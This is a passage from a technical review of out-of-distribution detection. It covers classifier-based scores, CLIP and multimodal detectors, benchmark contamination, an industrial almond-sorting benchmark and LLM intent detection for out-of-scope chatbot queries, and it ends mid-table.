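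The error from indistinguishable features falls only slowly as models get larger. With the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, even after training on OOD examples. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The embeddings also contain enough information for an AUROC of almost 0.95, so for a model of this size, much of the remaining problem is knowing which features to use.

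Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. In one test, a RoBERTa classifier of newsgroup posts was trained without posts about Mac hardware. Detectors fitted only to ID data had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with labeled OOD examples reached 0.88.

However, some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. Balachandran found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark because the test treated memos as OOD, although the model had trained on them. After the model was retrained without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets found no sign that this mistake is common, so it cannot explain most of Li and colleagues' results.

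### Why more data can make uncertainty less useful

One proposed remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited training data. It differs from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree.

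The method seems well suited to unfamiliar inputs. Many boundaries can separate the cats from the dogs in a set of 20 photographs. Some would put an airplane on the cat side and others on the dog side, and this disagreement can signal that the input is unfamiliar.

With a million photographs, the boundaries that still fit the data may be almost identical. All the networks then classify the airplane as a cat, and there is no disagreement left to flag it, although the airplane is no more like a cat than before. Li and colleagues saw this in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer represented a range of plausible parameters. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it performed about as it does with an ordinary classifier.

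The argument holds if in-distribution data determine every relevant part of the model, but they don't always. If a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, an airplane may activate features that stay constant across all of them. No number of such photographs would determine how to weight those features, so plausible models could still disagree about the airplane.

### The cost of training on outliers

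Outlier exposure has a different drawback. Because it trains a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of inputs, the classifier may also be unsure about a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most new classes, but it was over 10% less accurate on images of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections.

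Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already measured this drawback in *The Best of Both Worlds*. The table gives some of their results, with random noise as the covariate shift. DUL is their method.

| Known classes | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure, ImageNet images | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
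| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure, smaller outlier set | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL, ImageNet images | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure, other ImageNet classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, so a team that tested only on clean images would miss the damage. On the 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy on noisy images but improved detection only slightly.

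A theorem in the same paper helps explain the conflict. It gives a lower limit on the classifier's loss under covariate shift:

loss under covariate shift ≥ C − √2 × √(outlier loss − log K) − 2d

Here C is a constant, K is the number of classes, and d measures how differently the classifier can behave on covariate-shifted inputs and on new classes. The outlier loss cannot fall below log K, its value when the classifier gives every class the same probability. As training lowers the loss toward this minimum, the square root shrinks and the limit rises. But if d is large, the limit is too low to matter, so the theorem does not prove that every classifier will perform worse.

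DUL avoids most of the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of only probabilities. Evidence of 90 for "cat" and 10 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and so does evidence of 9 and 1, but the total evidence is much smaller in the second case. Training can therefore lower the total evidence for outliers while leaving the class probabilities about the same. DUL's results suggest that the loss of accuracy comes from how outlier exposure uses outliers, and that training on outliers does not always cause it.

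### Testing for wrong predictions

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues raised the other objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), three years before Li and colleagues' paper. They observe that researchers working on OOD detection usually say their methods will catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether a score can identify inputs from another dataset. They argue that researchers with this aim should test whether the score identifies wrong predictions.

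One of their examples is a classifier that separates apes from bears. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a gibbon "ape", though its training data included no gibbons, but also labels a badly lit photograph of a familiar kind of bear "ape". An OOD test that counts the gibbon as unfamiliar and the bear as familiar rewards a detector for rejecting the right answer and accepting the wrong one.

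The two aims lead to the same decision when the input belongs to a new class. If a classifier can only answer "ape" or "bear", any answer it gives for a house number is wrong. The aims lead to different decisions under covariate shift, which a good classifier can often handle, and when the classifier makes mistakes on ID inputs.

A classifier's mistakes on ID inputs can easily outnumber the OOD inputs it receives. If 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the classifier is 90% accurate on the rest, it makes 990 mistakes on ID inputs and 100 on OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the latter 100, or about 9% of the wrong predictions.

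Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, and the third most confident is wrong. Accepting them one at a time, most confident first, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the average would have been 0.063. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

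They compared scores from four research fields on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. The tests covered ordinary ID images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The table gives the AURC as a percentage for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
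| Ordinary ID images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

No method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of tests. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that scores designed for OOD detection do best mainly on far-OOD classes, although the Mahalanobis distance also did best on the nearer CIFAR-10 classes in this table.

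They also found that ordinary number formats can worsen the baseline's results. In 32-bit format, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the scores and lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions from 0.95 to 0.86. Using 64 bits removed almost all of this drop.

Later work by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, supports the main result. Simple probability scores were again best at catching mistakes on ID images. For new classes, the best score depended on the network and on how far the new classes were from the known ones. The study used both AURC and a newer measure, AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs, including rejected ones.

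Engineers working on safety-critical systems have adopted a similar aim. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls it out-of-model-scope detection and judges a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same definition and points out that a classifier often misclassifies some of its own training data, even though that data is not OOD.

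In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines a similar term, "out of scope", more narrowly. An input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on. A monitor that checks for these features could reject a confident landing estimate even when the runway image looks normal.

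### Reasons to keep looking for unfamiliar inputs

A score can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what we want to know, just as a high temperature is good evidence of infection without being a direct measure of it. Detectors built from classifiers often work well in this sense, especially on far-OOD images. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes give reasonable benchmark results. They show that this success is not guaranteed, but engineers can measure how often a score fails in a particular application.

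Engineers can also use results from other networks to choose a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted good detectors for a new network from how its training embeddings clustered, without any OOD data for that network. Their choices closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the best single detector used everywhere and the ideal detector. The prediction relied on OOD tests of an earlier network, so it still required some knowledge of unfamiliar inputs.

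Operators may also want to know about new classes for reasons unrelated to any single prediction. A hospital would want to know that patients with a new disease are arriving, even if the classifier recommended the right treatment. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that OOD alarms can guide active learning, in which people label the examples most likely to improve a model. For that purpose, a misclassified photograph of a known animal and a photograph of a new species need different responses. Current OOD scores do not separate them well, according to *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024).

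Covariate shift is also not always something a model should simply handle. Anthony and colleagues treat ink on skin images as OOD because it makes the classifier less accurate and is not mentioned in the images' medical records. An alarm is useful until someone builds a classifier that remains accurate on images with ink. A failure detector would ideally flag only the images that the classifier gets wrong, but a dermatologist might prefer to review every image with ink on it.

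Li and colleagues concede that broad pre-training over many classes generally improves detection, because a model that has seen varied data learns features that its final task does not require. In a comparison of 54 models, those pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. However, ImageNet-OOD comes from that same collection, so these models had already seen the images that were meant to be unfamiliar.

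### Which objections apply to language models

The objection that a model has no reason to learn the relevant differences is weakest for an LLM that has not been fine-tuned. Its training covers far more than a bank's list of intents, so its embeddings may well distinguish a question about trains from one about a blocked card. Irrelevant features are still a problem, because a distance score gives no extra weight to the differences that matter for the task. In Saghir's test on hateful tweets, for example, a classifier trained on labeled examples did better than guessing, while distance computed from the same embeddings did worse.

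The objection applies fully to classification scores from a fine-tuned language model. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on ID sentences, but on sentence pairs taken from image captions its logit scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96%, which is no better than guessing.

That result also shows why the choice of aim matters. The caption dataset has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so the two differ mostly in topic and style. The FPR95 alone doesn't show whether the detector failed, because accepting the captions was the right decision if BART classified them correctly.

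The likelihood ratio between a base LLM and a fine-tuned copy largely avoids the criticism that detection asks the wrong question, because it compares two distributions. Its weakness, as the tests on news stories showed, is that general text may poorly represent the inputs that arrive in practice.

Maximum concept matching, a detector based on CLIP, uses a softmax score, so it also doesn't separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is out-of-distribution. NegLabel and EOE, which also use CLIP, add names for things outside the task. This resembles adding a class for "anything else", which Li and colleagues consider the most natural remedy. They warn that such a class works only if its examples represent the inputs that will arrive, and the same condition applies to the added names.

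A prompted LLM can be asked the intended question in plain words, so the argument about misspecified scores does not directly apply to it, but Jaeger and colleagues' criticism still does. In the robot-arm experiment, the LLM recognized most of the confusing objects, but its alarms did not predict when the robot would fail. Similarly, a bank could detect out-of-scope queries almost perfectly and still not know how often its chatbot misreads a request to block a card.

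## Does broad pre-training cover the inputs that matter?

Supporters of pre-trained models argue that training on hundreds of millions of images already covers most of the inputs a network could receive. Critics reply that common benchmarks overstate how well these models perform, and that the models fail on specialized images such as those from factories and satellites.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) made an early case for pre-training in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after it had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet collection. With the Mahalanobis distance, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of about 0.85. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they tried the task themselves.

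### From the training data to the user's list

In older research, an input was OOD if it came from a different distribution than the training data. That definition doesn't suit CLIP, whose training data covers a vast range of subjects. Miyai and colleagues therefore define OOD inputs for CLIP as those that "do not belong to any ID class text provided by the user".

Xu and Ding give a similar definition for language models. It includes a list of known classes C and a set of test inputs, each drawn from P_in or P_out, two distributions that differ by a semantic shift. A detector built on a pre-trained model must decide whether an input belongs to P_out and, if it does not, assign it to a class in C. The definition includes no training data because the model may need no training for the task.

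Under both definitions, a user can turn an ID image into an OOD one by deleting a name from the list. Neither definition requires the model to recognize the classes on the list. If the list names 12 varieties of wheat, a close-up of a grain from one of them is ID even if CLIP cannot tell the varieties apart, and a photo of a zebra is OOD even though CLIP recognizes zebras easily. Broad pre-training therefore has to cover the known classes as well as the unknown ones.

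### Test images that show the known classes

Contaminated benchmarks can make a detector look worse or better than it is. It looks worse when images labelled OOD contain ID objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet. In both Places and Species (a collection of wildlife photographs), more than half the images showed something from an ImageNet class. The share was 42% for SSB-hard, a popular near-OOD test, and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants.

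Some of these images come from classes that overlap by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

OOD test images that contain in-distribution (ID) objects penalize better models most. In one example, a photo of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges, so the test counted its answer as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful detection. In the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained ID objects.

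Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this contamination. They inspected every image and kept 5,879 in 64 classes. Zero-shot CLIP had looked promising on earlier tests, but on NINCO it was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Contamination therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's weak results on near-OOD images.

### Test classes that the model has already seen

A detector can look better than it is if its pre-training data included the classes meant to be unfamiliar. Fort and colleagues' result may be inflated for this reason, since their pre-training data, ImageNet-21k, contains many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

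Their test of CLIP went further by giving the model the names of both the 100 known classes and the ten CIFAR-10 classes it was supposed to detect. The AUROC was 0.948. For the same pair of data sets, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, report 0.74 for a version of CLIP that received only the known names. Xu and Ding object that using the real outlier names contradicts the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are unknown. Later methods such as NegLabel and EOE have to guess the outlier names.

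*ImageNet-OOD* shows how hard it is to avoid both kinds of contamination. It is meant to test for new classes without any change in photographic style, because detectors react strongly to style. For example, zooming in on a photo of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the photo's ViM and ReAct rankings by almost 40%. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore takes its images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as the usual ImageNet photos.

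The benchmark contains 31,807 images from 637 classes. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and removing mislabeled images took another six. The benchmark excludes all living things because the category system was unreliable. For example, the "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle but has no recorded link to the "cattle" class. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to test whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar animal, which is often the hardest case.

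The choice of ImageNet-21k also brings back the problem of prior exposure, which may explain part of DINOv2's good results on this benchmark.

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting the NINCO classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that don't. The table shows the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance with two vision transformers of the same design.

| Pre-training | Classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k | Other classes |
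|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| ImageNet-21k | 26.8% | 31.7% |

Pre-training reduced the error rate by about 34 percentage points for classes that the network could have seen and by 25 points for the rest. One group has only 9 classes and the other has 55, so the difference between 34 and 25 may mean little. But the large improvement for classes the network could not have seen suggests that pre-training helps mostly by producing better features, and less by teaching the network to recognize particular classes.

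A detector may also fail to flag a class that its network saw in pre-training. ImageNet-21k includes a "fur seal" class, and a transformer trained to classify its images identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO. But when a similar transformer was fine-tuned on the usual ImageNet classes, its Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of the same animals as ID, often confusing them with sea lions. The network may have lost the distinction between fur seals and sea lions during fine-tuning, or the distance score may not have used it.

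### Almonds on a sorting machine

A stricter test needs images that are rare on the internet. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed small objects as they fell through a prototype industrial sorting machine. The collection has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, including 387 classes of food and 57 of other things such as glass and stones. Each object appears only once, against the same blue background. In a check of 63,936 images, people found only 25 with unexpected contents.

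The benchmark has four tasks with different ID classes: seven kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 undamaged foods. There are four groups of OOD images:

- **Near-OOD:** other foods from the machine.
- **Far-OOD:** non-food objects from the machine.
- **Extreme-OOD:** ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other collections.
- **Synthetic-OOD:** 25 kinds of artificial image, such as noise or a plain black frame.

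Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc methods with two small networks that they trained from scratch. The networks classified 93% to 96% of ID images correctly. Averaged over all tasks and OOD groups, a method based on Gram matrices did best, with an AUROC of 0.955. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.811, and ReAct, one of the best methods on ImageNet, scored 0.829.

### How the Gram-matrix detector works

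Sastry and Oore introduced the method in 2020. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to a particular visual pattern at different positions in the picture. The detector checks whether the channels are active together in the usual way:

1. For each training image, take every pair of channels in a layer, multiply their activations at each position, and add up the products. These sums form the layer's Gram matrix.
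2. For each class, record the lowest and highest value that each entry takes in the training images.
3. For a new image, compute the same matrices and look up the ranges for the class that the network predicts.
4. Measure how far each entry lies outside its range and add up these deviations.

If F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, then:

G_ij = sum over k of F_ik × F_jk

An entry within its range has a deviation of 0. An entry below the minimum has a deviation of (minimum − value) / |minimum|, and one above the maximum has a deviation of (value − maximum) / |maximum|. The detector divides each layer's total deviation by the average total for ID images held back from training, so that no single layer dominates, and adds up the results.

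Suppose two channels have activations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) at three positions. Their joint entry is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4. If the second channel's activations were (0, 1, 2) instead, its total activation would be the same, but the joint entry would fall to 2. If the range for this class were 3.5 to 6, the deviation for an entry of 2 would be (3.5 − 2) / 3.5, or about 0.43.

The full method repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives more weight to the strongest ones. It needs no OOD examples.

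The sorting machine probably suits this method well because its lighting and background hardly change, so the training ranges should be narrow and small departures should stand out. The ranges would be much wider in ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods using a network's internal features did best on their data, while methods such as ReAct and ASH did best on ImageNet.

The Gram-matrix detector still makes mistakes that would worry a food company. At a threshold that accepted 95% of almonds, it also accepted 93% of rye flakes, 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Rejecting 5% of good food would usually also be too expensive, but at a threshold that accepted 99% of ID images, the detector missed 55% of near-OOD images on average across the four tasks.

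### CLIP's results on the almonds

Krumpl and colleagues tested CLIP on the almond task. The table compares two CLIP methods with detectors built on ConvNeXt-P, a network with 9 million parameters, while CLIP has 150 million. GalLoP adjusts CLIP using 16 ID training images. All values are AUROCs.

| Method and network | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching, zero-shot CLIP | 0.437 | 0.375 | 0.229 | 0.096 | 0.277 |
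| GalLoP, few-shot CLIP | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.873 | 0.756 |
| Gram matrices, trained from scratch | 0.914 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| ViM, trained from scratch | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.978 | 0.881 | 0.775 |
| ViM, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.964 |

Zero-shot CLIP did much worse than guessing. It tended to rank noise and blank frames as more familiar than almonds. One likely reason is that all seven class names describe almond products, so CLIP may divide its probability among them when given an image of a real almond. An unrelated image only has to match one name slightly better than the others to get a higher score.

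However, CLIP was poor at classifying the ID images. It classified 20% correctly with standard prompts and 34.7% with adjusted prompts and class descriptions, while guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. The test therefore shows that a list of names is not enough when the model can't reliably match them to images, but it doesn't show how well CLIP would detect outliers in a task it did well. GalLoP is more informative here, because it classified 78% of ID images correctly but still had an FPR95 of 86%.

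A team could discover the problem by checking CLIP's accuracy before using it. But that check requires labeled images, which zero-shot detection is supposed to make unnecessary.

The experiment also left out methods that add outlier names, such as NegLabel and EOE. These methods might have helped with photographs of landscapes or animals, which CLIP can recognize.

The last two rows of the table show that pre-training on everyday photographs helped even in a factory, once the network had also learned from factory images. ViM's average rose from 0.775 to 0.964 when the same small network started from ImageNet instead of from scratch, and the average for maximum softmax probability rose from 0.666 to 0.912. Part of the gain on extreme-OOD images may come from exposure, since some of them are ImageNet photographs. Exposure doesn't explain the gain on the near-OOD and far-OOD images, which came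 from the sorting machine.

The benefit of pre-training depended on the detector. Pre-training hardly changed the AUROC of the Gram-matrix method but raised its average FPR95 from 14% to 19%. The best AUROC with larger pre-trained networks was about 0.974, only slightly above the 0.965 of the small network trained from scratch.

### Camera traps and satellites

Almonds could be an unusually bad case for CLIP. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested nine CLIP methods on a wider range of images. They created three benchmarks:

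- **ImageNet-X** divides closely related ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes. For example, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is OOD.
- **ImageNet-FS-X** adds drawings, corrupted images and other changes in style to both groups.
- **Wilds-FS-X** uses wildlife photos from automatic cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images of buildings and land use (FMoW). Some images come from new camera locations or different years.

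| Test | AUROC of the nine methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ImageNet test | 0.90 to 0.95 | NegLabel |
| SSB-hard and NINCO | 0.60 to 0.83 | CLIPN-A |
| ImageNet-X | 0.67 to 0.81 | NegPrompt |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 0.62 to 0.75 | NegPrompt |
| iWildCam | 0.58 to 0.79 | NegLabel |
| FMoW | 0.51 to 0.56 | CoOp |

On satellite images, every method performed close to chance. Doing well on one test also did not reliably mean doing well on another. For example, NegPrompt was the best method on ImageNet-X and the worst on iWildCam. The low scores in the second row are partly misleading, because many SSB-hard images contain ID objects.

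As with the almonds, CLIP often failed to recognize the known classes. Its zero-shot accuracy was 8% to 15% on the wildlife photos and 20% to 23% on the satellite images. Training on a few examples raised accuracy on wildlife to over 40% with some methods, but it did not improve detection. Maximum concept matching had an AUROC of 0.76 without training and 0.71 with CoOp, which learns prompts from 16 images per class.

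Noda and colleagues found that CLIP does badly on these tasks, but they did not test a conventional classifier trained on all the ID images, so their results don't show whether an older method would do better.

### Combining CLIP with a trained classifier

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made that comparison on other specialized images. They use the term "zero-shot shift" for ID data that differs greatly from what CLIP saw in pre-training. Their method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities from three models:

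- an ordinary classifier trained on the ID images
- zero-shot CLIP, which uses only the class names
- a "probe", which is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings

The detector then computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities and treats a high value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the image shows an airplane. The three models put the probability of "cat" at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10. The average is about 0.52, so the combined answer is very uncertain, even though the ordinary classifier was confident.

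The table gives the AUROC for three sets of ID images. COOkeD used a ResNet-50 as its ordinary classifier, and all three methods used the same version of CLIP.

| ID images | OOD images | Maximum concept matching | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Near | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.925 |
| Satellite images | Far | 0.868 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| Textures | Near | 0.618 | 0.550 | 0.794 |
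| Textures | Far | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.689 | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.913 | 0.947 | 0.935 |

NegLabel detected far-OOD images well even when the ID images came from satellites. This suggests outlier names might also have corrected some of CLIP's worst errors on the almond task. But on near-OOD images, NegLabel did worse than the method without outlier names for both satellite images and textures. A dictionary is unlikely to contain the right word for an unfamiliar kind of land use.

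The combination did not always outperform its parts. In a comparison with a ResNet-18, the ordinary classifier scored slightly higher than the combination on near-OOD satellite images, with an AUROC of 0.949 against 0.943. On textures, the probe alone scored 0.807 and the combination 0.777. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 0.596 on the same textures, so its embeddings contained useful information that comparing images with class names did not capture. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) similarly argues that the main weakness of such detectors is unreliable image-text similarity, more than a lack of knowledge about outliers.

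CLIP helped most when familiar objects appeared in unfamiliar styles. On a version of ImageNet with drawings and corrupted photos, the ResNet-18 alone classified 49% of images correctly, and combining it with CLIP raised this to 65%.

COOkeD needs labeled training images and runs two large networks on each input. On the standard ImageNet test, some older methods that use only a trained classifier did better. SCALE, a relative of ASH, had an average AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.849 for COOkeD using the version of CLIP in the table and 0.885 using a larger version.

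### A test with current models

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer multimodal models understand images much better, but the available tests of them do not settle the question. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2-VL to suggest outlier labels for a set of ordinary food photographs and reached an average AUROC of about 0.993. But the OOD images had nothing to do with food, and the older method EOE reached 0.991 with the same model.

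*OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% on ID images to 59% on the benchmark's harder set of OOD images, where guessing would give about 50%. This measures how well the model handles unusual images, and a model could do badly on them while still recognizing that they were unusual.

A better test would give a current multimodal model the seven almond classes, with a written description and a few reference photos of each. Researchers would first measure how accurately it classified almonds. They would then mix in other foods and foreign objects from the machine, set the threshold to accept 99% of the almonds, and compare the model with a small fine-tuned network using ViM or Gram matrices. The images would have to be new and private, because ICONIC-444 is public and may be in the training data of recent models.

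If the model did as well as the small network, the claim of broad coverage would hold in at least one specialized field. If it classified almonds accurately but accepted wood pellets, the problem would be how it detects outliers. If it could not tell the almond classes apart, the critics would be right that pre-training had not covered the task. No one appears to have published such a test as of December 2026.

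Even an accurate model might be too slow for a sorting machine, which has to decide while the object is falling. In Krumpl and colleagues' measurements, the small network took 2.4 milliseconds per image and CLIP took 12.7. A large multimodal model would probably take much longer.

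## Can a language model tell where a task ends?

The second disagreement is about the limits of a task. Supporters of LLM-based detectors point out that an LLM can understand almost any request. Critics reply that understanding a request is different from knowing whether a particular system should handle it. The operator decides that, often for reasons that aren't in the request. One bank may let its chatbot discuss mortgages while another sends all mortgage questions to staff, so the same question is ID for one chatbot and OOD for the other.

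Even a correct answer can be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an LLM on a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about the software's configuration and documentation. If a user asks which treatment to choose, an accurate reply could breach regulations or the institution's policies.

Operators usually describe the task's boundary in the prompt. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) prompts an LLM for a German voice assistant with a list of skills, such as small talk, and some fallback labels for requests that match no skill. The list describes only what the system does, so the LLM has to infer what it doesn't do. Supporters of this approach argue that the list is enough, because an LLM can read and apply it.

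An LLM's embeddings do not show which requests an operator supports either. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used BANKING77, a collection of customer requests with 77 intents, and treated 38 intents as supported and 39 as unsupported. An LLM also reworded 500 supported requests without changing what the customer wanted. A Mahalanobis detector on an LLM's hidden layer rejected practically all the reworded requests, which it should have accepted, but only 18% of the unsupported ones.

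### Seven language models and a small classifier

A prompted LLM can at least read the list of intents. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) at Amazon tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six data sets of real queries. The queries came from a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements, an online gaming service and Amazon's own shopping data. For each query, the prompt contained a description of every intent and the most similar training examples. The LLM reasoned step by step, then chose an intent or rejected the query.

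They compared the LLMs with SetFit, a method that fine-tunes a small sentence-embedding model on a few examples. In an improved version, they also trained it on damaged sentences labeled as out-of-scope. For example, "looking for a gaming laptop" became "looking for a".

The table gives averages over the six data sets. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the model rejected.

| Model | F1 | Out-of-scope recall | Median time per query |
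|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.737 | 0.579 | 11.8 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.736 | 0.601 | 1.7 s |
| Mistral Large | 0.735 | 0.641 | 3.6 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0.597 | 0.333 | 1.6 s |
| SetFit, improved | 0.658 | 0.489 | 0.03 s |
| SetFit, original | 0.600 | 0.378 | 0.03 s |

The best LLMs chose intents more accurately than the small model, but even Mistral Large accepted more than a third of the out-of-scope queries. SetFit was about 56 times faster than Claude 3 Haiku.

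The results behind these averages varied widely between data sets. Haiku rejected 96% of the out-of-scope queries in one Amazon data set but only two of 56 in another, which came from a question-and-answer forum. On the gaming data, the original SetFit had a recall of 0.798, higher than any LLM's. These models are now old, so their exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistakes they made.

### Broad intents and long lists

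Arora and colleagues then examined how the list affects detection. They wrote requests for 20 narrow intents about laptop shopping, such as asking for laptops under a certain price or ones that arrive within a week. They merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and gave each model between one and five of the resulting intents.

Out-of-scope detection got worse as the intents became broader and more numerous, and it fell much more for the LLMs than for SetFit. Breadth had little effect on how accurately the LLMs classified in-scope requests. A likely reason for the decline in detection is that LLMs apply broad labels too loosely. If an intent covers recommendations by price and delivery date, a request for a laptop bag also resembles a request for a recommendation, even though the operator didn't include such requests in the intent.

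SetFit produced a graded score, while the LLMs only accepted or rejected each request. The LLMs' AUROC was therefore the average of the share of out-of-scope requests they rejected and the share of in-scope requests they accepted. This difference makes the two kinds of model hard to compare at any one point, but it probably doesn't explain why the LLMs' performance fell faster.

### Choosing a label first and checking it afterwards

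Arora and colleagues proposed a repair that splits the decision in two:

1. The LLM picks the best intent from the list, without the option to reject.
2. The detector takes the LLM's internal representation of the query and compares it with those of the training examples for that intent. If the average similarity is too low, it rejects the query.

In symbols, with h(x) as the representation of the query x and ŷ as the chosen intent:

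fit(x) = average of cos(h(x), h(xᵢ)) over the training examples xᵢ of ŷ

The detector therefore compares the query with one intent instead of the whole list. The second step adds about 0.3 seconds. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on the three public data sets.

| Data set | Out-of-scope recall, before and after | In-scope accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 0.465 → 0.715 | 0.842 → 0.767 |
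| Supplements | 0.376 → 0.782 | 0.863 → 0.736 |
| Gaming | 0.205 → 0.950 | 0.689 → 0.411 |

Recall rose sharply, but the system also mishandled more valid requests, handling only 41% of them correctly, which few operators would accept. Overall accuracy on the gaming data still increased from 36% to 78% because about 68% of the test queries were out-of-scope. If only 10% had been, accuracy would have fallen from about 64% to 46%. The threshold therefore has to suit the share of out-of-scope queries a system receives.

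### Unsupported requests from the same domain

*Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) tested GPT-4o on near-OOD requests without fine-tuning it. The tests used three public data sets and three from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications. In each, half of the intents were treated as supported and the rest as OOD. GPT-4o received every supported intent as a tool, plus a "fallback" tool for everything else.

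They also tried a hybrid in which a small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o confirms or rejects it after seeing examples of that intent. The fix by Arora and colleagues is similar but uses a similarity score instead of a prompt. The table gives the results for BANKING77.

| Method | F1 on supported intents | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|
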